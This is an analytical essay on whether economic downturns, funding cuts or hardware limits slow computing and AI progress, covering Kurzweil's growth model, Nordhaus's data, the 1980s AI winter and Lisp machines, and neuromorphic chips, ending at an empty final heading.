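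The boldest reading of the chart comes from the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who said in a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009) that there seems to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". Kurzweil's own claim is milder. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls recessions, including the Great Depression, "a fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth, and says that the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. Jurvetson's claim implies that computing doesn't need a healthy economy, while Kurzweil's implies that it may well need one but that the economy always recovers.

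### Better computers from better computers

Kurzweil expects the growth to sustain itself because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. He writes in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many of the design details of the next generation. Each technology eventually reaches a limit, but he argues that another then takes over.

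The appendix turns the first of these ideas into equations. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

V = a × W

dW/dt = b × V

V is the computing power a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and a and b are constants. More knowledge makes better computers (V = a × W), and better computers add to knowledge faster (dW/dt = b × V). Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = a × b × W, so knowledge and computing power per dollar both grow exponentially.

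Kurzweil thinks the real growth has been faster than that. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. To explain the acceleration, he adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, which also grow exponentially, at a rate g:

dW/dt = b × N × V, where N = N₀ × e^(gt)

The solution is a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

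W = W₀ × exp[(a × b × N₀ / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

Dividing dW/dt by W shows what this implies for a slump:

growth rate of W = a × b × N

In Kurzweil's model, computing improves at a rate proportional to the resources put into it. Suppose computing power normally doubles every year, and resources halve for one year before returning to their old path. Computing power then grows 1.4x that year instead of 2x and stays about 30% below its old path permanently, a delay of around six months. If resources halved permanently, the growth rate would halve too. Jurvetson's claim of "no coupling" therefore contradicts the model that is supposed to explain the chart.

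### What the chart leaves out

The version of the chart that Kurzweil published in 1999 had 49 machines for the whole century. None dates from between 1928 and 1939, so the line continues through the Depression without any data from those years.

Jurvetson also describes the machines as the price-performance leaders of their day, and a chart of record-holders can't fall. If nobody builds a better machine for five years, there is no new record to plot, and the line just connects the last record to the next one.

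The best-known chart in the chip industry has a gap of this kind. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. Mollick (2006) found that Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he could find hardly any from those years. The chips he left out would have fallen below the graph's line. Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, then reprinted the graph in popular articles without explaining the gap.

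A logarithmic scale makes even large setbacks hard to see. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by about fourteen powers of ten over the twentieth century, so on a chart 14 centimetres tall, each tenfold improvement takes up about one centimetre. Around 1930 the curve grows by about 27% a year. If all progress had stopped for two years, computing would have ended up a factor of 1.6 below trend. That is two millimetres on the chart, which nobody would notice because the points already scatter around the line.

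The date assigned to a machine is partly a matter of choice. Ilkka Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to 1983, when manufacturers were shipping it in large volumes. The seven years between those dates are far longer than most recessions.

Kurzweil's curve also predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. An H100 performs about 10^15 and sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so $1,000 spent on H100s bought less than a hundredth of the predicted amount. The curve's predicted growth rate for that time was about 2.1x a year, but Epoch AI has measured 1.49x for AI chips since 2023. Computing has kept growing exponentially, but the acceleration that Kurzweil built into his model has not continued.

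### Tuomi's objection

Tuomi mainly criticized Moore's law, which he thought had never been valid. Many people by then believed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever giving. Tuomi checked it against Intel's processors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, though irregularly, then every 33 months or so after the 80386 processor, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Doubling every 18 months from Intel's first processor in 1971 would have produced a chip by 2000 with some 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million on Intel's actual chip.

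Kurzweil answers that Moore's law is only the latest part of a much longer curve. His chart plots calculations per dollar, which can keep rising when growth in transistor counts slows, because engineers also raise clock speeds and improve designs. This is a fair reply as far as transistors go, because irregular growth in one component doesn't refute exponential growth in the whole machine.

But Tuomi also made an economic argument, which the reply does not refute. He thought chips had improved so fast because conditions were very unusual. Demand was close to unlimited for decades, so manufacturers could sell whatever they could make. The microprocessor also let them pass much of the cost of designing complex systems on to the people who wrote software for it. If Tuomi is right, we would expect a smooth curve even if progress depended heavily on money, because money had rarely run short.

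### Nordhaus's longer record

The economist William Nordhaus compiled an independent series that can be used to check Kurzweil's curve. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers the price and performance of 253 devices, starting with a clerk working by hand. He set the clerk's speed at one unit, roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. He found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

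Nordhaus and Kurzweil agree that computing has improved enormously, but disagree about when the growth began. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) estimates that efficiency improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the Second World War, or about 2.3% a year. Kurzweil's curve shows a more than tenfold improvement between 1929 and 1939 alone. If Nordhaus is closer to the truth, the Depression is a poor test of whether downturns slow progress in computing, because there was little growth to interrupt.

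Demand for office machines recovered during the 1930s, but partly because of new government work. IBM, which made punched-card machines, won a 1936 contract to process the records of the new American Social Security system.

Manufacturers built about 780,000 calculating devices between 1911 and 1920, up from 120,000 in the previous decade, so the First World War evidently didn't stop the industry from expanding. Around the Second World War, Nordhaus finds a "major break in the trend", after which computer power grew by an average of 55% a year until 2001. The size of the break is uncertain because his measure of performance changes at about the same time, from the speed of addition to operations per second. But the technology changed too, from mechanical parts and relays to vacuum tubes, and governments paid for the early electronic machines because they needed to break codes and calculate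 the paths of shells. The war did affect the growth of computing, but it sped it up, whereas people worry that a recession would slow it down.

Growth was uneven after the war as well. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that in Nordhaus's data, performance grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. A tenfold improvement takes almost nine years at 30% and about four at 80%. The 1960s were a boom decade in most rich countries, so a strong economy didn't guarantee fast progress. This supports Kurzweil's claim that the business cycle matters little, but it is evidence against a smooth curve that one can safely extend. A forecaster in 1965 who extrapolated from the previous twenty years would have been badly wrong about the next ten.

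### The slumps of 1985, 2001 and 2009

The chip industry has had several slumps of its own, and financial pressure during a slump can stop a technology that already works. In an early one, in the mid-1980s, Intel had a one-megabit memory chip ready for production. To become a significant supplier, it would have had to spend an estimated $400 million on new facilities when, as Moore recalled, nobody in the business was making money. Intel left the market for this kind of memory, which it had led for 15 years.

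A shortage of money pushed one leading company out of memory chips, but the chips kept improving because other companies were willing to invest in making them. According to Mollick, foreign competition played a critical role in keeping the industry on pace with Moore's law during those years.

Investment in computing can fall sharply in an economic downturn. The downturn of 2001 hit the whole industry. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third, and spending on chipmaking equipment fell by about two fifths, then fell again in 2002. In 2009 sales fell by about a tenth and equipment spending by nearly half, though equipment spending more than doubled the following year.

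*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that the cost of computing continued to fall rapidly, with no slowdown until the mid-2010s. This is the best evidence for Kurzweil's side, because productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s and stayed slow, yet computing kept getting cheaper at about its old rate for another decade.

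Coyle and Hampton fit one growth rate to the years before 2005, another to 2005–2015 and a third to the years since, so their method can't rule out a short interruption. A year without progress in 2009, followed by a quick catch-up, would not show up in the ten-year average. But the data make it unlikely that the financial crisis did lasting damage to the rate of improvement.

Supercomputers kept setting records through both slumps. Japan's Earth Simulator became the fastest in 2002, at about five times the speed of the American machine it displaced. IBM's Roadrunner became the first to pass 10^15 operations a second in mid-2008, and by late 2009 another American machine was about 70% faster. But governments paid for these machines and had ordered the first two before the slumps began. These records are therefore weak evidence of how private investors would treat a project of similar size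 in a bad year.

### The end of Dennard scaling

The clearest slowdown in computer hardware began around 2004, between the two downturns. Until then, engineers relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. If they shrank a transistor and lowered its voltage in proportion, it switched faster and used less power, so a given area of chip produced no more heat than before. Each new generation of chips could therefore hold more transistors and run them faster. The number of steps a processor takes each second, known as its clock speed, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000.

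Dennard scaling broke down when transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when switched off. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, and faster clocks would have made chips too hot. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 billion steps a second. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used the extra transistors to build several processors, or cores, on each one.

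This worked only for jobs that programmers could divide among the cores. Coyle and Hampton compare two kinds of benchmark, one that times a single task and one that counts how many tasks a system completes in a given period. Single-task performance grew more slowly after about 2005. The number of tasks completed kept growing at nearly its old rate until about 2015, when its growth slowed as well. By then Moore's law was also running into physical limits, as components became harder to shrink.

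Both slowdowns came during economic expansions, and engineers' difficulties with heat and size explain them better than a shortage of funds does. This supports the view that recessions have not been the main influence on hardware progress. The slowdowns also weaken Kurzweil's theory that progress continues because a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. Twenty years after Dennard scaling ended, nearly all computers still use silicon transistors. Designers instead got more out of the same technology, with GPUs for example, but these improvements did little to speed up a single long calculation.

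### Steady prices and unsteady budgets

Even a perfectly smooth record of price-performance wouldn't settle whether advanced AI is hard to slow. Calculations per dollar is a ratio, so it doesn't change when people buy fewer computers. If every customer halved its order next year but paid the same prices for the same chips, Kurzweil's chart would look the same.

The downturn of 2001 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If computing per dollar improved by 80% that year, in line with Nordhaus's average for the preceding two decades, customers would have bought 80% more computing than the year before had sales been flat. With sales down by a third, they would have bought only about 20% more. This is only an illustration, because chip sales include many products besides computers, but it shows that purchases of computing can fall far short of what flat sales would have bought even while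 the price of computing stays on trend.

AI would have less protection from a similar fall because its hardware now improves more slowly than computing did in the 1990s. At 1.49x a year, better chips would only just offset a one-third cut in spending, leaving the amount of new compute bought that year about the same as the year before.

The historical record also provides better evidence about short slumps than long ones. Chipmakers cut investment sharply in 2001 and 2009, but they still had products in development, and orders recovered within a few years. The Depression lasted much longer and would be the better test of what happens when investment stays low, but Kurzweil's chart has no machines from that period, and Nordhaus finds hardly any growth then that the Depression could have slowed.

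## The state computer programmes and AI machines of the 1980s

Funding for AI fell sharply in the late 1980s, after Japan and the United States had spent heavily on machine intelligence and several companies had built computers specially for AI programs. Ordinary computers kept improving during the decline. AI funding and the hardware AI runs on usually grow together, so this episode makes it easier to consider them separately.

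In the 1980s, most AI researchers worked with facts and rules that people wrote by hand. Their main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist, such as a doctor's rules for diagnosing an infection. In 1984 two leading researchers, Roger Schank and John McDermott, warned that enthusiasm had got out of control. They feared that pessimism among researchers would spread to the press and then to funders, ending serious research. People began to call this an AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter.

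### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ministry wanted computers that reasoned instead of calculating. For example, a program can infer that Anna is Carl's grandmother from a rule about grandparents and the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father. The project aimed for at least 100 million inferences of this kind a second, about a thousand times what a typical workstation could do. Its engineers planned to reach that speed by having many processors work on a problem in parallel.

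The government spent more than ¥50 billion, or several hundred million dollars. By 1992 the project had produced several parallel inference machines and advanced the programming languages for them. But it failed commercially, and less specialised computers soon became faster than its machines.

Fear of Japan helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win money for its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the agency commissioned and then stopped funding. DARPA planned to improve chip-making, parallel computers and AI software together, and to combine them in machines that could see, hear, speak and think. It promised the armed forces a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders.

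### What a Lisp machine did

American AI researchers wrote most of their programs in Lisp, a language that represents both data and programs as lists. A list can grow while the program runs, and can contain numbers, words or other lists. This suits programs that deal with objects the programmer knows little about in advance, but it makes extra work for an ordinary computer. The computer must keep finding memory for new items, checking each item's data type, and clearing out items the program no longer needs, a process called garbage collection.

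Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues describe in *Symbolics, Inc* how engineers at MIT designed a computer around these tasks in the 1970s. Their Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with each piece of data to record its type, so the hardware could check types while the program ran. Its processor had built-in support for common Lisp operations, and later models had instructions for garbage collection.

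The difference shows up even in a tiny program for calculating factorials. The program took 16 instructions and 576 bits of memory on the PDP-10, the computer researchers had been using, and 10 instructions and 160 bits on the Lisp machine. The PDP-10 could also address only about 262,000 memory locations, too few for a large expert system, and it divided its time among many users, while a Lisp machine served one user at a time. Russell Noftsker claimed that the Lisp machine made programmers ten times as productive, but he had a commercial interest as the first chief executive of Symbolics, the leading manufacturer.

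### How cheaper workstations caught up

In March 1984 DARPA authorised spending $2.76 million on 30 Symbolics machines for its researchers, or about $92,000 each after a discount of roughly a third.

Two years later the researchers wanted general-purpose workstations instead. Machines from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become powerful enough to run Lisp, and they could run other software too. Roland and Shiman report that Lisp machines cost three to four times as much, even at DARPA's discounted prices. DARPA bought 23 Suns in February 1986, had 45 on order by June, and almost stopped buying Lisp machines.

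Low sales kept Lisp machines expensive. Manufacturers had built perhaps 7,000 by 1988, whereas the makers of general-purpose chips could spread their development costs over a much larger market. If ordinary computers improved by 55% a year, the post-war average that Nordhaus found, they would overcome a fixed fourfold design advantage in a little over three years.

In *The Lisp Machine*, Withington (1991) blamed the machine's decline on the failure of many manufacturers, the move to standard systems, and advances in processors with simpler instructions. He worked for Symbolics, and still thought reports of the machine's death were "greatly exaggerated".

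Lisp Machines Inc., which had refused to give DARPA large discounts, went bankrupt in 1987. Texas Instruments' industrial automation and AI businesses lost money that year, partly because a major customer, which Tech Monitor presumed was Lisp Machines, had gone bankrupt. Texas Instruments and Xerox later stopped making Lisp machines. Symbolics' product sales fell by 45% in two years, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

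Graylin and colleagues put much of the blame on Symbolics' management. The company built its own monitors, let its researchers set the agenda, and for years wouldn't sell its software without its expensive hardware. These mistakes surely hurt Symbolics, but a shared problem with price better explains why all four manufacturers got into trouble.

The Lisp machine is therefore a poor precedent for the idea that specialised chips will sustain AI when general-purpose hardware falls short, because in that case general-purpose hardware made up for the shortcomings of specialised machines. Today's AI chips are in a stronger position because they sell in the millions, but they would lose some of that advantage if demand for AI collapsed.

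The Connection Machine, another computer designed for AI, survived a little longer because it had other uses. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, proposed it in 1981 because he wanted to build a machine that could think. DARPA paid for much of its development. It had up to 65,536 very simple processors, and from 1987 it could also do the arithmetic that scientists needed. The 1991 model used standard processors like those in Sun's workstations. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, still went bankrupt in 1994.

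### Two rounds of cuts

The first cuts at DARPA came from Congress's effort to reduce the federal deficit and had little to do with AI. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 required cuts across the government. President Reagan exempted military personnel and his missile-defence programme, so the rest of the Pentagon had to cut more. The budget for DARPA's main computing offices fell by 31% between January and July 1986, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

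Within Strategic Computing, the hardware budget fell more than the AI budget. Funding for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while AI funding fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million.

The later cuts reflected a judgement about AI itself. In the autumn of 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He thought expert systems relied on clever programming for narrow tasks, not on general principles of intelligence. He compared using existing methods to pursue AI to trying to row to the moon, which would be impossible however many people rowed. Under Schwartz, spending on AI and robotics fell by about a third in two years.

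| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing | DARPA's AI and robotics | Symbolics' product sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $68m | – | – |
| 1986 | $104m | – | $102m |
| 1987 | $102m | $47m | $82m |
| 1988 | $132m | – | $56m |
| 1989 | – | under $31m | – |
| 1990 | under $100m | – | – |

The two DARPA columns overlap because Strategic Computing paid for part of the AI work. Strategic Computing's budget peaked in 1988, while Schwartz was cutting AI, so its total does not reflect those cuts. From 1990, a new federal programme for high-performance computing received far more money than Strategic Computing ever had. The government was still willing to pay for faster computers but had lost confidence in using them to build thinking machines.

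Private companies were losing faith too. The four start-ups that had led the American expert-systems business all made losses in 1987–88 and cut staff. One of them, Teknowledge, merged with another company in 1989 and later lost its stock market listing.

These figures probably overstate the decline, because successful AI often stopped being called AI. Phillips (1999) titled a thesis on the decade's start-ups *If It Works, It's Not AI*. DARPA moved machine intelligence under "software" in its plans for the 1990s. It also restored much of its basic AI funding for 1991, so at least at DARPA, the AI winter was shorter and milder than the name suggests.

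### Whether more money would have helped

Some people involved in Strategic Computing blame the budget cuts for its failure to achieve more, and they have a reasonable case. DARPA sharply reduced its purchases of prototype parallel computers, which left programmers with too few machines to develop software on. The teams working on the driverless vehicle and on military planning never got the parallel computers they had expected. Carnegie Mellon University acquired one experimental vehicle instead of five.

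But the central software project had problems that money alone wouldn't have solved. DARPA had hired two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general tool that others could use to make expert systems for almost any purpose. It renewed both contracts in 1986, despite the cuts. Soon after Schwartz took over, he told both companies to expect no further contracts and less than full funding to finish the work. Teknowledge's tool arrived late, did less than the company had promised and didn't sell. The lost funding may have contributed, but Roland and Shiman also judge that the design was too ambitious and that Teknowledge's researchers had too little experience with such complex software.

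Japan's government, by comparison, kept the Fifth Generation project going for the full ten years. The project got no closer to general machine intelligence than the Americans did, and Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead in AI and software grew over the period. The two programmes differed in many ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but the Japanese result makes it hard to believe that steadier funding would have made Strategic Computing succeed.

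More computing power didn't solve the problem either. Researchers had hoped their programs would become intelligent on faster machines, but methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones. Schwartz thought the field lacked both computing power and ideas, and said a missing idea couldn't be created "by a crash program". *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that some obstacles were perhaps insurmountable and that the effort came too early.

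The money produced some narrow systems that worked. A naval planning system did in 90 minutes what had taken staff about 15 hours. By 1987 a speech system at Carnegie Mellon could recognise 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, up from a vocabulary of 250 words in early 1986. Schwartz, who cut most AI work, gave speech recognition more money because its researchers could measure their progress. Better funding would probably have produced more of these narrow systems sooner, but the evidence that it would have produced general intelligence is very weak.

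### What happened to hardware and neural networks

The AI winter had little effect on hardware because AI accounted for so little of the demand. A senior IBM official told Schwartz that the company had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with the Japanese in mainframe computers. That was as much as Strategic Computing spent in a decade. Businesses, scientists and eventually video game players paid for the improvement in chips, and AI researchers benefited.

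Researchers may have had more computing power during the winter than before it. A budget cut by a third still buys twice as many machines if each costs a third as much. This is a rough guide, because most research money pays for salaries, but researchers who kept their jobs could expect a better computer every few years. An AI slump today would be different, because AI companies now pay for much of the development of advanced chips.

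Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, were never central to the 1980s boom, and they were spared some of the cuts. Schwartz reduced spending on expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990, but started new programmes in neural modelling and machine learning. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small neural network to steer the university's experimental vehicle. The same year, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one with about 10,000 adjustable numbers to read handwritten postcodes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

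Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the network that convinced most researchers, in 2012. It had about 60 million adjustable numbers and learned to recognise objects from 1.2 million photographs. Training it took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. The Connection Machine of 1988, one of the most advanced machines that DARPA had paid for, could sustain between 2 billion and 10 billion operations a second on large problems. At that speed, training would have taken roughly one and a half to eight years, so nobody could realistically have trained AlexNet in the 1980s.

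That supports the view that neural networks had to wait for better hardware, but not that they had to wait until 2012. AlexNet ran on two video-game graphics cards that together cost about $1,000. If computing per dollar improves by 55% a year, a team with a hundred times that budget, or $100,000, could have afforded the same training run about ten years earlier. A large laboratory in 2002 could easily have spent that much if anyone had thought the experiment worth the money.

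Scepticism about neural networks may therefore account for some of those ten years, and the disappointments of the 1980s probably contributed to it. It is hard to say how many, because money and hardware weren't the only things missing. In 2002 researchers had not yet worked out some of the training methods that AlexNet used, and its million labelled photographs came from a collection that other researchers gathered from the web only in the late 2000s.

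## Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate features of neurons, usually by sending brief signals only when something changes. AlexNet's artificial neurons, by contrast, were numbers in the memory of two graphics cards. A relatively small group of researchers has tried to build neuromorphic chips since the 1980s, when the engineer Carver Mead coined the word "neuromorphic". Advocates hope the chips will approach the efficiency of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Some also think AI could keep advancing on these chips if GPUs stopped improving or governments restricted them.

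### How a spiking chip works

A neuron in the brain collects signals from other neurons, and when enough of them arrive close together it fires a short pulse, or spike. Most neurons are silent most of the time. Spiking chips use a simplified version of this rule:

v(t) = λ × v(t−1) + Σ w × s(t)

Here v is the neuron's charge, and λ is the fraction of it left after leakage in each time step. Each input has a weight w, the strength of its connection, and s is 1 if that input has just spiked and 0 otherwise. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and v returns to zero.

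Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9, and two inputs have weights of 0.6 and 0.5. When the first input spikes, v becomes 0.6. If the second spikes one step later, v reaches 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04 and the neuron fires. If it spikes two steps later, v reaches only 0.486 + 0.5 = 0.986 and the neuron does not fire. The output therefore depends on when the spikes arrive. A neuron that receives no spikes requires almost no calculation.

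Part of the energy saving comes from keeping memory close to computation. A GPU keeps most of a large model's weights in separate memory chips, and fetching a number from there can use hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research chip that keeps weights next to the circuits that use them. Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 neurons, and the cores send one another only nonzero messages.

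The rest of the saving comes from skipping neurons that don't spike. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, a conventional chip does a million multiplications to pass signals from one layer to the next. If only 2% of the neurons spike in a time step, a spiking chip does 20,000 additions. But a spiking network may need many time steps to reach an answer. After 50 steps at this rate, it has done a million additions, and most of the advantage is gone.

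### Why large models suit other hardware

Today's language models offer few chances to skip work in this way. They consist mostly of matrix multiplications, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. These are usually dense, meaning nearly all the numbers are nonzero, so the chip has to combine every input with every weight.

GPUs also reduce the number of memory accesses per calculation. They fetch a block of weights once and apply it to many words, or to requests from many users, before fetching the next block, so hundreds of calculations share each fetch. Neuromorphic chips have their clearest advantage when data arrive a little at a time and need an immediate response, as with a camera pointed at a mostly empty road.

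### From SyNAPSE to Hala Point

DARPA, which had lost confidence in AI in the late 1980s, started the SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to build electronics that could approach the scale of a brain. The agency gave IBM about $53 million, and in 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons. TrueNorth could detect people, cars and cyclists in low-resolution video at 30 frames a second while using 63 milliwatts.

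IBM also reported that TrueNorth used 176,000 times less energy per event than a general-purpose processor simulating the same spiking network in software. Nobody would run that simulation just to recognise cars, so a fairer baseline would have been a conventional neural network that did the same job equally well on an efficient chip. Yann LeCun objected at the time that spiking networks had never come close to the best accuracy on any task of interest.

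In 2016, IBM's TrueNorth, the best-known spiking chip, came close to the best accuracy on several image and speech tests, though IBM had trained the networks on GPUs. The same team's next chip, NorthPole (2023), still placed memory beside the processing units but no longer used spikes. In the team's most competitive result, NorthPole ran a standard image-recognition network and processed about 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. IBM reported smaller advantages over newer GPUs.

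SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, had a different purpose, which was to let neuroscientists simulate up to a billion neurons. Steve Furber's group linked a million simple processors, of the kind found in phones, through a network designed for very small messages. They finished the machine in 2018, after about £15 million of funding. It became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which spent about €607 million in total between 2013 and 2023 but did not achieve its early ambition of simulating a whole human brain.

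In 2018, researchers ran the same model of about 80,000 neurons on SpiNNaker and on a conventional computer cluster. To match the cluster's accuracy, SpiNNaker had to run about 20 times slower than real time, and it used about as much energy per event as the cluster. Better software later let SpiNNaker run the model in real time. Still, much of its expected energy advantage had disappeared when it was compared with a well-programmed conventional machine.

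Intel introduced its first Loihi chip in 2017 and Loihi 2 in 2021. In 2024 it delivered Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

| Machine | Year | Neurons | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 1 million | about 0.07 W |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | up to 1 billion | up to about 100 kW |
| Loihi 2 (one chip) | 2021 | up to 1 million | about 1 W |
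| Hala Point | 2024 | 1.15 billion | up to 2.6 kW |
| Human brain | – | about 86 billion | about 20 W |

Neuron counts are a poor guide to what these machines can do, because their neurons are much simpler than real ones and most of them have never learned a difficult task. Arithmetic speed is a more useful measure. Intel rates Hala Point at up to 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about as many as ten H100s. On paper, Hala Point needs well under half the power of those ten GPUs, though Intel's best efficiency figures rely on networks in which most connections are missing.

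### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues, some of whom work at Intel, ran most of a language model on Loihi 2. They had to choose an unusual model, in which each weight can take only three values (−c, 0 or c), so the chip can replace matrix multiplication with additions. Unlike a Transformer, which looks back at every earlier word, the model keeps a running summary of the text, so the computation per word doesn't rise as the text gets longer. It has 370 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

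Researchers put one layer of a language model on each of 24 chips and measured the speed and energy use per token (a word or piece of a word). The comparison with the other chip depends heavily on that chip's workload.

| Chip and model | Writing: tokens a second | Writing: energy per token | Reading: energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370M parameters | 41.5 | 0.4 J | 3.7 mJ |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 400M Transformer | 12.8–15.2 | 0.7–1.2 J | 6.8–11.7 mJ |
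| H100, same 370M model | 13.2–13.5 | about 10 J | 0.9–6.1 mJ |

Loihi 2 generated text roughly three times as fast as the Jetson, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, and used about half the energy or less. Compared with the H100, it used about one twenty-fifth of the energy. But the H100 was generating one reply for one user, which leaves nearly all of a large GPU idle. When the H100 processed a 16,000-token input, whose tokens it can handle in parallel, it was about 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy per token. A data centre that serves many users at once can keep its GPUs much busier than the text-generation test did.

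The model also performed poorly, averaging 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33%. A conventional model with 500 million parameters scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues had not yet used the chips to run the layers that convert words into numbers and numbers back into words.

Abreu and colleagues' most discouraging result for scaling up may be the increase in energy use. They estimated from one chip that generating text would take 59 millijoules per token, but on the 24-chip system it took 405, nearly seven times as much. Only one layer works at a time during generation, and the other chips use power while idle. They expect to recover much of the lost efficiency with better engineering, and they found that the loss of speed from adding chips levelled off after about five. The full model would need 31 chips. With the same number of parameters per chip, all of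 Hala Point would hold a model of about 14 billion parameters, which is still small for a language model.

In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced a larger machine, Darwin Monkey, which has over two billion neurons and draws about 2,000 watts. The university said it had run a DeepSeek model on the machine, but that alone doesn't show how efficiently the machine runs such models.

Learning on the chip is rarer. The best recent example is *All On-Board* (2026), in which a Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with the simulated cart also running on the chip. Training used over 1,000 times less energy than it did on the baseline, a Dell gaming laptop's processor. An older data-centre GPU was about as inefficient as the laptop, though that test used different software and number formats. Balancing a pole is a beginner's exercise in machine learning, and the network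 is so small that a GPU spends most of its time on overheads. The result is promising for small robots that have to learn while operating, but we can infer very little from it about training a large model.

### The argument for a second route

*Neuromorphic Chips* (Elton, 2016) presents much of the case for neuromorphic chips as a second route. Elton argued they were the logical next step after GPUs, because GPUs had been designed for graphics while neuromorphic chips put neural networks directly into hardware. Some designs would still work with a quarter of their components defective, so he expected them to be cheaper to make. He thought a path to human-level AI was already visible, and that even if some governments banned it, "it will be realized by someone, somewhere".

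In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster describe a design that would be much harder to restrict. Researchers put a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on a surface, and the wires form a tangled network by themselves. Electrical signals change the junctions between wires, somewhat as experience changes connections in a brain. Making such a network doesn't require the clean rooms or extremely precise machines of a chip factory. If hobbyists could one day buy kits to make these networks, governments would find AI development very hard to monitor.

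But neuromorphic chips are a second route to advanced AI only if they can be used without GPUs, and it's hard to see how they could be. The biggest difficulty is training. Standard training works out how a small change in each weight would alter the final error, then adjusts the weights accordingly. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually changes nothing, and occasionally changes the output abruptly. Researchers get round this by treating the spike as a smooth curve during training. They normally train the network on GPUs, then copy it to the neuromorphic chip. Rager and Webster expect their wire networks to need a separate digital computer for training too, and admit that methods for training them purely by changing their connections don't yet exist. A government that cut off the supply of GPUs would also cut off the supply of trained networks for these chips.

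The software would take time as well. Abreu and colleagues wrote low-level code for Loihi 2 and had to replace ordinary operations, such as square roots, with approximations the chip could handle. Companies with millions of lines of GPU code, and thousands of engineers who know it, would face the same work on a far larger scale. AI programmers might speed this up, but someone would still have to find out which large models can learn well when adapted to these chips.

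Neuromorphic chips don't all depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Samsung made TrueNorth, and Intel makes Loihi 2. However, a factory that can make Loihi 2 could also make conventional AI chips. In a shortage, its owner would presumably make the chips AI companies were ready to use, which today are chips for matrix multiplication. Only the self-assembled wires would avoid advanced factories, and they are the furthest from training anything like a modern model.

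Neuromorphic chips attract far less investment than mainstream AI chips. Buyers spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on mainstream AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia earned $89 billion from data centres in the three months to July 2026, or nearly a billion dollars a day. The Human Brain Project, which funded neuromorphic computing as only one part of its work, cost less over ten years than Nvidia's data-centre business now earns in a day.

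### Whether brain-like hardware will matter

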